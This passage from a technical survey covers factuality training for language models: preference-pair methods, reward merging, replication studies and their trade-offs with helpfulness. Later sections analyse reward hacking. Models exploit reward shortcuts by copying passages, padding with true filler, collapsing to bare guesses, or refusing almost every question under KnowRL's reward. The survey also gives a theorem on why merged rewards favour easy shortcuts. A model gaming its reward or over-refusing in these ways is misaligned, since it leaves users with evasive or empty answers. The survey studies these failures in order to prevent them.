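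The difference in length between two answers doesn't show whether training on the pair will teach a model anything about facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference pairs to update a model's knowledge, reports that on one dataset the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as long on average. But rejected answers were nearly as long in pairs that differed only in style (134 words) as in pairs that differed in facts (146 words). In one comparison, ordinary DPO lowered all three models' scores from their levels before preference training, while a version that treated the two kinds of pairs differently raised them.

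### When the preferred answer contains the error

Length matching controls for length in pairs that a fact-checker has ranked. Most preference data comes from general judgments instead, so the preferred answer may be wrong. For example, an annotator comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". Training on that pair with ordinary DPO would make the wrong answer more probable.

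*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, from January 2026, deals with such pairs directly. Its method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains an error. If the preferred answer has an error and the other doesn't, F-DPO swaps them. It then adds a margin to the loss:

L = −log σ( β · (m − λ·Δh) ), with Δh = h_l − h_w

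After the swap, Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer has an error and 0 if the two labels are equal. Pairs with equal labels follow the original preference, as in ordinary DPO.

The researchers set λ to 100, so the weight on a pair with a factual difference is σ(β(100 − m)). If β is 0.1, as in *FLAME*, this weight starts at almost exactly 1 instead of 0.5 and falls to one half only when m reaches 100. A λ of 50 would still give a starting weight of 0.99, which fits the finding that results were similar for values between 50 and 100. The drawback of such a large margin is that training keeps pushing the model away from the reference on these pairs long after an ordinary pair would have lost its influence.

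The dataset started with about 80,000 general comparisons from the Skywork collection. GPT-4o-mini labeled every answer for factuality, and a language model rewrote some correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. The rewrites supply pairs that differ mainly in their facts, so the model should have little opportunity to judge by style or length instead. After balancing, the dataset had 45,000 pairs. Only the chosen answer was factual in 20,000 of them, both answers were factual in 15,000, and neither was in 10,000.

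The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality on held-out questions, with each part of the method added separately.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
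| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models less factual. The margin helped more than the swap on every model except Gemma-2-9B, even though some chosen answers still had errors without the swap. This may be because a large margin alone effectively discards misordered pairs, while the swap makes them usable for training. In the formula, an unswapped misordered pair has Δh = −1, and with β = 0.1 its starting weight drops to about 0.00005.

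In tests on two smaller models, F-DPO cut the rate for Llama-3.2-1B from 43.2% to 30.0% but raised it for Gemma-2-2B from 9.8% to 11.6%. Ordinary DPO raised Gemma's rate more, to 14.2%.

These gains would probably be smaller on a different test. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, and the held-out questions came from the same collection as the training data. Its grades had a 0.8 correlation with human grades on a sample. But on AlpacaEval's questions, it scored all seven F-DPO models within 0.16 points, on a 10-point scale, of the same models before F-DPO training. The best outside evidence is TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, where F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5% and ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

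### A and B under each design

The judge gives B a preference score of 0.8 and A a score of 0.6, although 3 of B's 30 claims are unsupported and all 12 of A's are supported. The table shows how each design treats these two answers. It converts the preference scores to *FLAME*'s scale of 1 to 5, which gives A 3.4 and B 4.2, and assumes that length is proportional to the number of claims.

| Design | What happens | Answer reinforced |
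|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | B is chosen over A | B |
| Truthfulness alone (2023) | The pair is reversed | A |
| *FLAME* | The factuality pair is dropped, the preference pair stays | B |
| *FLAME* with a weighted sum | B scores 8.7 and A 8.4 | B |
| *FactAlign*'s factuality labels | Both answers are undesirable, but their supported sentences are desirable | neither as a whole |
| Length matching | The pair is dropped | neither |
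| F-DPO | The pair is reversed and gets a margin | A |

*FLAME* drops the factuality pair because the ratings differ by 0.8, more than the limit of 0.5. This filter prevents a factuality pair from rewarding an unhelpful answer, but it also removes the cases where the judge most strongly prefers the answer with errors. If the ratings differed by 0.3, *FLAME* would keep both pairs, one favoring A and the other B. The combined loss would be lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring A equaled the share of training draws that favor A, about 85% at the published mixing ratio. If training drew the two pairs equally often, they would cancel out.

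Length matching drops the pair both because A is 60% shorter than B and because its precision is exactly 0.1 higher. This avoids teaching the model that A's brevity is good but leaves the disagreement between A and B unresolved.

F-DPO's result depends on how the labeler, GPT-4o-mini, labels A. Its instructions were to mark an answer as faulty if it contained any error, was vague, or left out critical facts. If it marked A as faulty for leaving out a critical fact, both answers would have the label 1 and B would remain the chosen answer.

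### What a fixed set of pairs leaves out

A preference pair records which answer is better but not by how much. In the 2023 design, the loss treats a pair with precisions of 0.90 and 0.89 the same as a pair with 0.90 and 0.30. Requiring a minimum gap removes the first pair but doesn't give the second more weight. F-DPO's margin restores only part of the missing information, because its labels don't distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with thirty. A margin proportional to the difference in precision, λ·(P_w − P_l), would restore the rest, but it would require checking every claim.

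Binary labels also can't rank two answers that both contain errors. F-DPO keeps the original preference for these pairs, so a well-written answer with ten errors can be chosen over a plainer one with a single error. Removing all 10,000 such pairs raised the average factuality score for four of five models, but it also raised the share of answers scoring below 5 for three. It is unclear whether these pairs do more good than harm.

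Fixed pairs also go out of date. The developer samples and checks the answers before training starts, and as the model changes, it writes fewer answers like the ones in the dataset. If it no longer makes B's three mistakes, training on a pair that penalizes them does little to improve the model, and no pair covers any new mistakes it has begun to make. Huang and Chen found that repeated passes over the same data made results worse, while resampling over three rounds raised F1@100 from 77.1 to 86.5. Each round also brought new questions, so some of that gain may come from having more data.

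Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by checking new answers at every step, but it doesn't always produce better results. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five factuality methods, two using fixed data and three using live sampling, and neither group did clearly better. They used smaller training budgets than the original papers, which may have hidden a difference that only appears once a model has moved far from its starting point.

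## Does factuality training cost helpfulness?

Training a model to make fewer errors can make its answers less helpful in three ways. The answers may contain fewer correct details, like answer C, which gives only one safe sentence. They may be less relevant, like answer D, which is padded with correct claims that don't address the question. And a judge may rate them lower, which can reflect missing or irrelevant details but also the judge's taste for length or confident detail.

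Studies often measure only one of these drawbacks and report the result as helpfulness, although a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Why some loss of detail is expected

Suppose a model could make five claims in answer to a question, with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Assume these confidences are accurate, so a claim with a confidence of 0.8 is true 80% of the time. To write an answer with a given number of claims, the model should pick the ones it is most confident about.

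| Claims stated | Confidence in the last one | Expected correct claims | Expected wrong claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 0.26 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 3.34 | 0.66 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.74 | 1.26 | 75% |

If the model drops the last two claims, its precision rises from 75% to 91%, but on average it loses one correct claim along with one wrong one. If its knowledge stays fixed, a model that already picks its claims this well can't become more precise without losing some correct details.

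Real models don't choose which claims to drop this well, so they can become more accurate without losing as many correct claims. A model that drops two of its five claims at random keeps 2.24 correct claims on average, and its precision stays at 75%. If it learns to drop the two most doubtful claims instead, it keeps 2.74. If it could learn exactly which claims were true, it would keep all 3.74 correct claims and make no errors. It could also add facts that it knows but usually leaves out. Improvements like these shift the whole trade-off curve instead of just moving the model along it, as saying less would.

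Telling the two apart requires both precision and the number of correct claims. If both rise, the curve has shifted. Amatya and colleagues found such a shift when they retested the released *FactAlign* model. It made 32.4 supported claims per answer, up from 30.5 for its starting model, and 12.0 unsupported ones, down from 14.7.

A rise in precision is harder to interpret when the number of correct claims falls, but *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) includes a useful control. The researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies, used a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations to remove claims that were probably false, and then trained the model to imitate what was left. Precision rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but claims per answer fell from 63.1 to 10.5 and refusals rose from 1% to 29%. Excluding refusals, the number of correct claims per answer fell from roughly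 19 to 8.

In the control, the researchers kept a similar number of claims but chose them at random. Precision still rose to 53.4%, with 12.5 claims per answer and a similar number of refusals. So about half of the gain required no information about which claims were true. A model trained on short answers presumably states what it knows best and stops. The other half must come from better selection, since the answers were nearly the same length. The researchers limited the length of all training answers to make the comparison fair, so part of the loss of detail was by design.

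### Detail and ratings can move in opposite directions

Chen and colleagues trained two baselines for their reinforcement learning method. One learned only to imitate the model's own most precise answers. The other did the same and then trained with DPO on the length-matched pairs. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, and GPT-4o judged each model's answers against the untrained model's.

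| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation training reduced the model's correct details by a quarter, but its win rate with the judge did not fall. DPO restored the lost details and improved precision by another 12 points, yet the win rate fell to 37.8%. On Factory, the set of especially hard questions, the DPO model's precision rose from 22.2% to 50.9% and its supported claims more than doubled, but it won only 30.1% of comparisons.

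A loss of detail can't explain those results. The DPO model may have given less relevant answers, as the models trained on precision and detail without a judge's verdict did, but Chen and colleagues did not measure relevance separately. Their training pairs did not reflect overall quality, so the training did not penalize less useful answers.

Most of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO in the table depends on including the judge's verdict in the reward. Without the verdict, reinforcement learning's win rate was 43.5%, which eliminates about 11 of the 16.6 points between the last two rows. Fresh sampling and the other differences between the two procedures account for at most 6 points.

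The same study also shows that less accurate answers can be rated higher. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, beat the similar but non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B in 68.0% of comparisons, although its precision was 38.3% against 51.4%. QwQ stated more correct facts on average, but not on Factory, where both models made about nine supported claims per answer. QwQ's precision there was only 13.9% against 22.6%, so it must have added many unsupported claims, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers 75.7% of the time. The two models also differ in style and training, so the errors may not be why GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers. But a factuality method that removed QwQ's extra claims might well lose a comparison like this one even if it removed nothing true.

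Some papers report no drop in ratings. Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward, left Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score almost unchanged. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports that its method, F-DPO, preserved or improved helpfulness on AlpacaEval's questions compared with both the untrained models and ordinary DPO. The smallest model's score, for Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 7.11 to 7.60. F-DPO's training data included ordinary preferences, so it trained for quality as well as accuracy.

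### Five methods retested

Amatya and colleagues published the largest independent check in October 2026. They tested five methods: *FLAME*, *FactAlign*, the reinforcement learning method of Chen and colleagues, and two methods trained on short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. They first tried to rebuild each method in its original setup. Then they trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on the same questions. None of the five reproduced in full.

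*FLAME* matters most here because it had reported better factuality with no loss of helpfulness. The retest used the same 70-billion-parameter model as the original. The last column shows win rates against a model trained the ordinary way, with imitation and instruction-following pairs.

| Training of Llama-2-70B | Published biography precision | Reproduced precision | Reproduced win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
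| Ordinary imitation | 44.7% | 53.9% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary imitation and DPO | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Factual imitation | 49.5% | 54.6% | 19.3% |
| Factual imitation and DPO (*FLAME*) | 47.9% | 54.2% | 37.7% |

*FLAME* again made biographies more precise than ordinary training did, though by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Its win rate was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. Correcting for length raised the win rate only to 38.6%, so a judge's preference for longer answers doesn't seem to explain the low win rate.

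Part of the gap was already there after imitation, when the factual version won 19.3% of comparisons and the ordinary one 26.1%. That difference may not be due to factuality, because only the ordinary version also learned from examples of how to grade answers. Amatya and colleagues also had to replace the original reward models, which Meta never released, and use a newer GPT-4 judge. With one training run, they could not determine which of these changes lowered the win rate. Their result casts doubt on the claim that *FLAME* doesn't reduce helpfulness, but it doesn't establish the size of the reduction.

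KnowRL shows how a score can improve while a model becomes nearly useless. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

When p is below two thirds, this is less than the 1 point for refusing. In four runs that skipped KnowRL's initial imitation stage or used the learning rate in the released code, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of training questions. With the imitation stage and the published learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%, so the reward doesn't always lead to near-total refusal.

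However, the released KnowRL model refuses to answer many questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a short-answer test, its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, much as the original paper reports, because that measure excludes refusals.

FAITH had a similar problem with long answers. Its training data consists of short answers to quiz questions, and after the imitation stage its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

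### The common benchmark

For the comparison on one base model, Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore on 490 biographies and 248 general factual requests from AlpacaEval. They also had a language model judge whether each claim addressed the request, then recalculated the scores without credit for filler claims. The table shows the biography results, with K = 20 for F1.

| Method | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only |
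|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| *FLAME* | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| *FactAlign* | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method made the model substantially more factual. FAITH's high precision comes from answers with almost no content. The only other significant gain, a 0.017 improvement in F1 for Chen and colleagues' method, disappeared in a check with a slightly higher K. On the AlpacaEval requests, the four methods that produced long answers had precision within four points of the untrained model's 61.8%.

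The relevance filter gives some idea of whether training makes answers drift from the question. Filler was common with every method that produced long answers. One answer about a garden designer named Diego Suarez began with a disclaimer that the model had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. That answer came from an early run of Chen and colleagues' method without the judge's verdict in the reward, but adding the verdict made no measurable difference in such a short run.

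Training did not clearly cause the filler, though. On biographies, filtering lowered precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model, more than for any trained model. On the AlpacaEval requests, the drop was largest for the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method, at 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. This is consistent with a small loss of relevance, but the difference between the two models' filtered precisions was not significant.

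The human audit suggests that the filter removed too many claims. Two annotators, who did not see the automatic labels, judged 300 claims drawn equally from the untrained model and the five methods. Where they agreed on relevance, they confirmed the filter's decision for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so there is probably less filler than the filtered scores imply. The annotators also found these judgments hard. They agreed on relevance for 84% of claims and on whether web evidence supported the claim for 78%, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

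The choice of evidence affected the comparison more than the choice of method. When answers were checked against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, *FLAME* and the method of Chen and colleagues moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and the gain for Chen and colleagues' method was statistically significant. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. The same answers can therefore make a method look harmful or beneficial, depending on the evidence used to check them.

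### What the retest can't rule out

The original gains may still be real despite these results. Amatya and colleagues ran each of the five methods once on the common benchmark, with smaller training budgets than in the original papers. To save memory, they trained only LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights, and left the model's original weights unchanged.

Retraining with Chen and colleagues' method lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model had barely begun to learn what the reward favors. At this early stage, a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's only about a third of the time, well below the published 54.4%.

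*FLAME* was at a different disadvantage on the common benchmark. It depends on a model imitating its own answers to factual questions, but for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Amatya and colleagues reused the imitation data from their 70-billion-parameter experiment. The smaller model therefore learned from answers written by people and by a different model.

The common benchmark also doesn't measure overall quality. It can show lost details and irrelevant claims, but not whether readers would find *FactAlign*'s answers, for example, less useful than before.

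### Paying for useful detail

A reward that penalizes errors but gives no credit for content doesn't encourage the model to keep details that readers need. In the customer-support study by Stoianov and colleagues, rewarding precision alone led to fewer unsupported statements but more evasive replies than rewards that included coverage. The agent left parts of requests unanswered or passed customers to a human operator. An incomplete reply is less helpful in this setting even when it is correct, because the customer still needs the operator.

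Qwen3-4B also covered fewer of the key points on its checklists under Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, but most of the drop came from one set of questions, biographies written from memory, where coverage fell from 39% to 4%. Coverage on the biographies fell just as far under a reward for coverage alone, so the penalty for unsupported sentences can't be the main cause. On the other three sets, average coverage fell only from 48% to 43%. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, however, lost coverage on all four sets.

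After training with their softer reward, which combined full support with checklist coverage and a judge's verdict, Qwen's average coverage rose from 0.46 to 0.50 and more of its answers were fully supported. It also won 29.2% of creative writing comparisons, up from 20.8%. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 0.55, but fewer than 10% of the answers were then fully supported.

More coverage doesn't always raise a judge's rating. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a precision term to a reward for covering the items on a checklist. The term requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model trained for coverage alone beat the untrained model in only 22.1% of comparisons. The model trained with the precision term won 74.1%, with shorter answers and similar coverage. Removing text can raise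 the rating if the reward identifies text that the reader doesn't need.

A reward can also pay for more specific answers. "The United States" and "Honolulu" are both correct answers to where Barack Obama was born, but a precision score treats them alike. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, rank the correct answers to each question from most to least informative and use the reward

- 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, where level 1 is the most informative
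- 0 for declining to answer
- −1 for a wrong answer

In their example, the hospital where Obama was born is at level 1 and the country is at level 3. If the model is 95% sure of the country, naming it earns about 0.50 on average. Naming the hospital earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance of being right, so the model should name the hospital instead only if it is at least 75% sure. If it has no vaguer answer to give, it should decline to answer when it is less than 50% sure of the hospital.

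They first taught several small models to decline questions the models got wrong, then trained them with DPO on preferences derived from this reward. On QAMPARI, which asks for lists, Llama-3.1-8B found 17.4% of the correct items, up from 8.9%, while its precision stayed at about 22.5%. Training therefore seems to have improved the tradeoff between completeness and precision. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, precision rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. This is a more ordinary tradeoff, with fewer questions answered but a higher share of those answers correct.

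All of these tests call for short answers or lists, so they don't show how the reward would affect an essay with dozens of claims. In a sample of 200 errors, 13% were answers much longer than the original model's, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to associate length with informativeness.

### Letting the user choose

No single point on the curve suits every reader. Someone checking a drug dose may want only the claims in the first two rows of the confidence table, while someone planning further research may want those in all five rows. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to take the desired precision as part of the question.

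They had Mistral-7B write biographies of 500 people and rate its confidence in each claim. For factuality targets from 10% to 100%, a program removed the least confident claims until the rest met the target according to FActScore. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into fluent text, and the model learned to produce each version when given the matching target. The table shows how often the model's answers about 183 new people met the target.

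| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Simply asking for more reliable information didn't work. Training helped most at the strictest setting, but even the trained model missed the target more than three quarters of the time. Oddly, the table shows that a user who wants 80% precision would do better to ask for 100%. An answer with no errors also meets the 80% target, so asking for 100% meets that target at least 23.6% of the time, while asking for 80% meets it 18.7% of the time.

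Gong and colleagues describe the result as an outward shift of the trade-off curve, because the trained model generally stated more facts at the same precision, but they acknowledge that its curve lies close to that of the untrained model with a target in the prompt. The method's main benefit so far is that the user's request has some effect on precision. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of question. A larger model that estimates its own uncertainty better might follow the targets more closely.

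### What human readers think

Nearly all the ratings above come from language models. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because of its cost; they estimated that factual checking alone would cost about $4 per answer. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, people labelled individual claims but did not rate whole answers.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* includes human ratings of detail. Two annotators read 100 biographies by the trained Mistral model and scored each from 0 to 2 for detail, ignoring whether it was true. The average was 0.95, or about 1.15 without the 17 refusals. Both annotators gave the top score to 37% of the biographies, which read like short encyclopedia entries. The lowest-scoring biographies included true but uninformative sentences such as "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

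The annotators agreed closely, but they did not score the untrained model's biographies, which the researchers describe as always quite detailed. They also rated detail rather than usefulness. A reader who knew that about 70% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies were wrong might prefer the vaguer ones.

Evidence from people using a product is rarer still. In RedNote's live test, repeat searches fell slightly with the gated model, which suggests that users found what they needed slightly more often. But that assistant works from retrieved documents, so it can often correct an error without leaving out a detail.

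## Which shortcuts each merge rewards

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, even when they are undesirable. One way to examine a merge rule is therefore to find the easiest answer that earns a high reward under it. The table lists this answer for each rule. Of the four invented answers, A is accurate, B is detailed but contains errors, C is evasive and D is padded.

| Merge rule | Cheapest high-scoring answer | What blocks it |
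|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, little weight on preference | True filler claims, as in D | Enough weight on a judge's verdict |
| Weighted sum, much weight on preference | Fluent, detailed text with errors, as in B | More weight on factuality |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Text with errors that still clears a low factual reference, as in B | A reference level suited to each question |
| Limit on the average error rate | Safe answers to some questions, which offset errors in others | A penalty for each answer's own excess errors |
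| Product | A well-liked answer with a few errors, as in B | A steeper curve for precision |
| Cap | Well-written text with any number of errors | A penalty that grows with the number of errors |
| Hard gate | A shorter answer with fewer chances to fail | A more accurate checker and credit for content |
| Anchored gate | A single safe sentence, as in C | A minimum of relevant content |
| All-or-nothing factuality reward | A single safe sentence, as in C | A strong enough KL penalty |
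| Sentence or segment rewards | More true sentences, as in D | Penalties larger than the bonuses |
| Preference pairs | Any feature the chosen answers share, such as brevity | Pairs matched on that feature |

Most of these safeguards against shortcuts work only at the right setting. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, answers got shorter when the KL penalty was weak. Chen and colleagues found that putting more weight on detail brought less relevant facts back into the answers. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the same reward, the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, even though it included the judge's verdict.

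### When one shortcut replaces another

Blocking a shortcut can also push training toward a different one. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that a checker found supported. In the table, an empty sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers appeared in the model's answers.

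| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Copying increased the reward because copied sentences are almost always supported. Before training, the sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying reduced copying by more than two thirds, but the model then refused most of the questions.

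Pham and colleagues got better results by changing which sentences they rewarded. Their method rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. It then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate among the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by a median of 46%. No shortcut increased by more than a preset margin. Two judges rated the answers about as good as the untrained models' answers and better than those from any alternative method.

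### Why equal treatment favors the easier score

The copying problem arose from a single score that overlooked something important. Merging can create a shortcut even when both scores are accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting with a primary score, such as correctness, and an auxiliary score, such as brevity. Each score is 0 or 1, and the model chooses among three kinds of answer:

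- A **worthless** answer earns neither score.
- An **easy** answer, such as a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary score. With probability η it earns the primary score as well.
- A **hard** answer, such as a worked solution, earns both scores with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary score alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

So η measures how compatible the two scores are, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both.

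A merge rule treats the two scores alike if it gives the same reward, m, to an answer that gets either score alone. Let b be the reward for an answer that gets neither score and h the reward for one that gets both, with b < m ≤ h. Averaging the two scores gives b = 0, m = 0.5 and h = 1.

1. Easy and hard answers both earn h with probability η, so only the remaining cases can separate them.
2. In those cases, an easy answer always earns m, while a hard one earns m with probability ρ and b otherwise. The easy answer's expected lead is therefore (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(m − b), which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1.
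3. Under GRPO, a higher reward never lowers an answer's advantage if the other rewards in the group stay the same. Easy answers therefore have a higher average advantage than hard ones, whatever the model currently tends to write.
4. Worthless answers have the lowest average advantage of the three. Their probability shrinks toward zero.
5. That leaves easy and hard answers. Advantages average to zero, so the easy answers' average must be positive and the hard answers' negative. Each update then moves probability from hard answers to easy ones, until nearly all answers are easy.

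With η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, for example, an easy answer earns 0.6 on average and a hard one 0.32.

The model's starting point affects how long training takes to reach the result, but not the result itself. In one calculation, the model began with 45% hard answers and 5% easy ones, and ρ was 0.9. Training favored the hard answers at first. The easy ones eventually took over, but took about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. A short test run could therefore make a rule look sound even though it fails later in training.

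Whether this drift is a failure depends on what the developer wants. If correctness is worth w_P and brevity is worth w_A, a serious attempt is the better choice only when ρ·w_P > w_A. When serious attempts almost never succeed, a short guess may be the best answer.

The same inequality implies that, with Dr. GRPO, hard answers win if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. A ratio of 0.3 is safe on a question where ρ is 0.5 but fails on one where ρ is 0.2. In the original GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can also erase a small weight. A training set with both easy and very hard questions may therefore have no single safe weight.

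### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, combines the anchored gate with a procedure for choosing the anchor. The reward is again F·(1 + λq)/(1 + λ), with the primary score in place of F and the auxiliary score in place of q. An answer that earns only the auxiliary score gets 0, the same as one that earns neither score. At λ = 1, an answer that earns only the primary score gets 0.5. With η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, an easy answer then earns 0.2 on average and a hard one still earns 0.32, so the hard answer now earns more.

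They prove in their second theorem that the probability of hard answers then approaches 1 for any starting point and any λ > 0, if ρ > 0 and η < 1. An answer with only the auxiliary score always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can't be positive. Hard answers keep a positive average advantage as long as they sometimes succeed.

This guarantee assumes that the developer anchors on the right score. To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each score alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy moves from the original, in KL divergence per token of the copy's own output. They anchor on the score that causes the least movement. This should work because shortcuts such as nine-token guesses are very rare in the original model's output, so a copy that adopts one moves a long way. The copies trained on auxiliary scores moved 2.8 to 23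 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the procedure chose correctness every time. Li and colleagues caution that a small movement doesn't prove a score is aligned with the developer's goal.

They tested the gate on hard mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the known one, and as brief if it had fewer than 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

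| Reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two scores | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Anchored gate, λ = 1 | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The sum produced a model that writes only a final number. A single attempt was right 20.7% of the time, and at least one of four was right 22.0% of the time, so the model must have repeated nearly the same guess each time. With the gate, pass@4 was about five points lower than with correctness alone, and answers were 44% shorter. The gate's weight, λ, needed little tuning. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ went from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

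Several more complex rules also ended up with nine-token answers. Standardizing each score separately gave a pass@4 of 0.217, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave 0.213. The log-sigmoid sum collapsed because it gives the same advantages as the plain sum when each score is 0 or 1. The two rules differ with graded scores, so this result is weak evidence about a log-sigmoid sum of precision and preference.

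The constrained version failed. It required at least half the answers to be brief, and once they were, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training then continued on correctness alone, but pass@4 still ended at 0.222, probably because the model was by then writing so few full solutions that training had nothing better to reinforce.

### Why the minimum fails

The minimum is 1 for an answer that is both correct and brief and 0 for any other answer. The first theorem doesn't cover it, because brevity alone gets no reward. The minimum still produced fewer correct, brief answers than the gate did, even though it rewarded only those.

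The starting model's low success rate may explain this. At first, only 1.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were brief, 4.9% were correct and 0.3% were both. Only answers that were both earned a reward, so a correct solution of 300 tokens earned the same as a wrong one. If the model samples eight answers per problem, at most about one group in forty would contain a rewarded answer. A bare guess is always brief, and by the end of training about a fifth of guesses were correct, so guessing earned a reward far more often than the model's initial answers did. The gate gives half the full reward for a long correct solution, so a model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions afterwards.

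The minimum did better when the model could already solve many of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B started at 55% accuracy on an easier set. Trained with the minimum, it learned to reason within a 128-token limit and ended between 55% and 62%. The gate reached 63%, and rewarding correctness alone reached 77%. The sum also avoided collapse in this case.

This matters for factuality because combining a hard gate with a judge's yes-or-no verdict gives exactly this minimum, and most of a small model's long answers would get no reward under it.

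### Anchoring on factuality

All of these experiments used mathematics or programming, where the anchor was hard to earn, whereas a model can easily get "no errors found" by saying little. The rest of this argument is untested reasoning from the theorem.

Suppose single safe sentences pass the fact check 95% of the time but never beat the reference answer. Full answers pass 30% of the time, and 90% of those that pass also beat the reference. With the fact check as the anchor and λ = 1, a safe sentence earns 0.475 on average and a full answer 0.285. Full answers earn more only if λ is above 2.4. Because the gate prioritizes whichever score the developer chooses as the anchor, it would reward evasive answers in this case.

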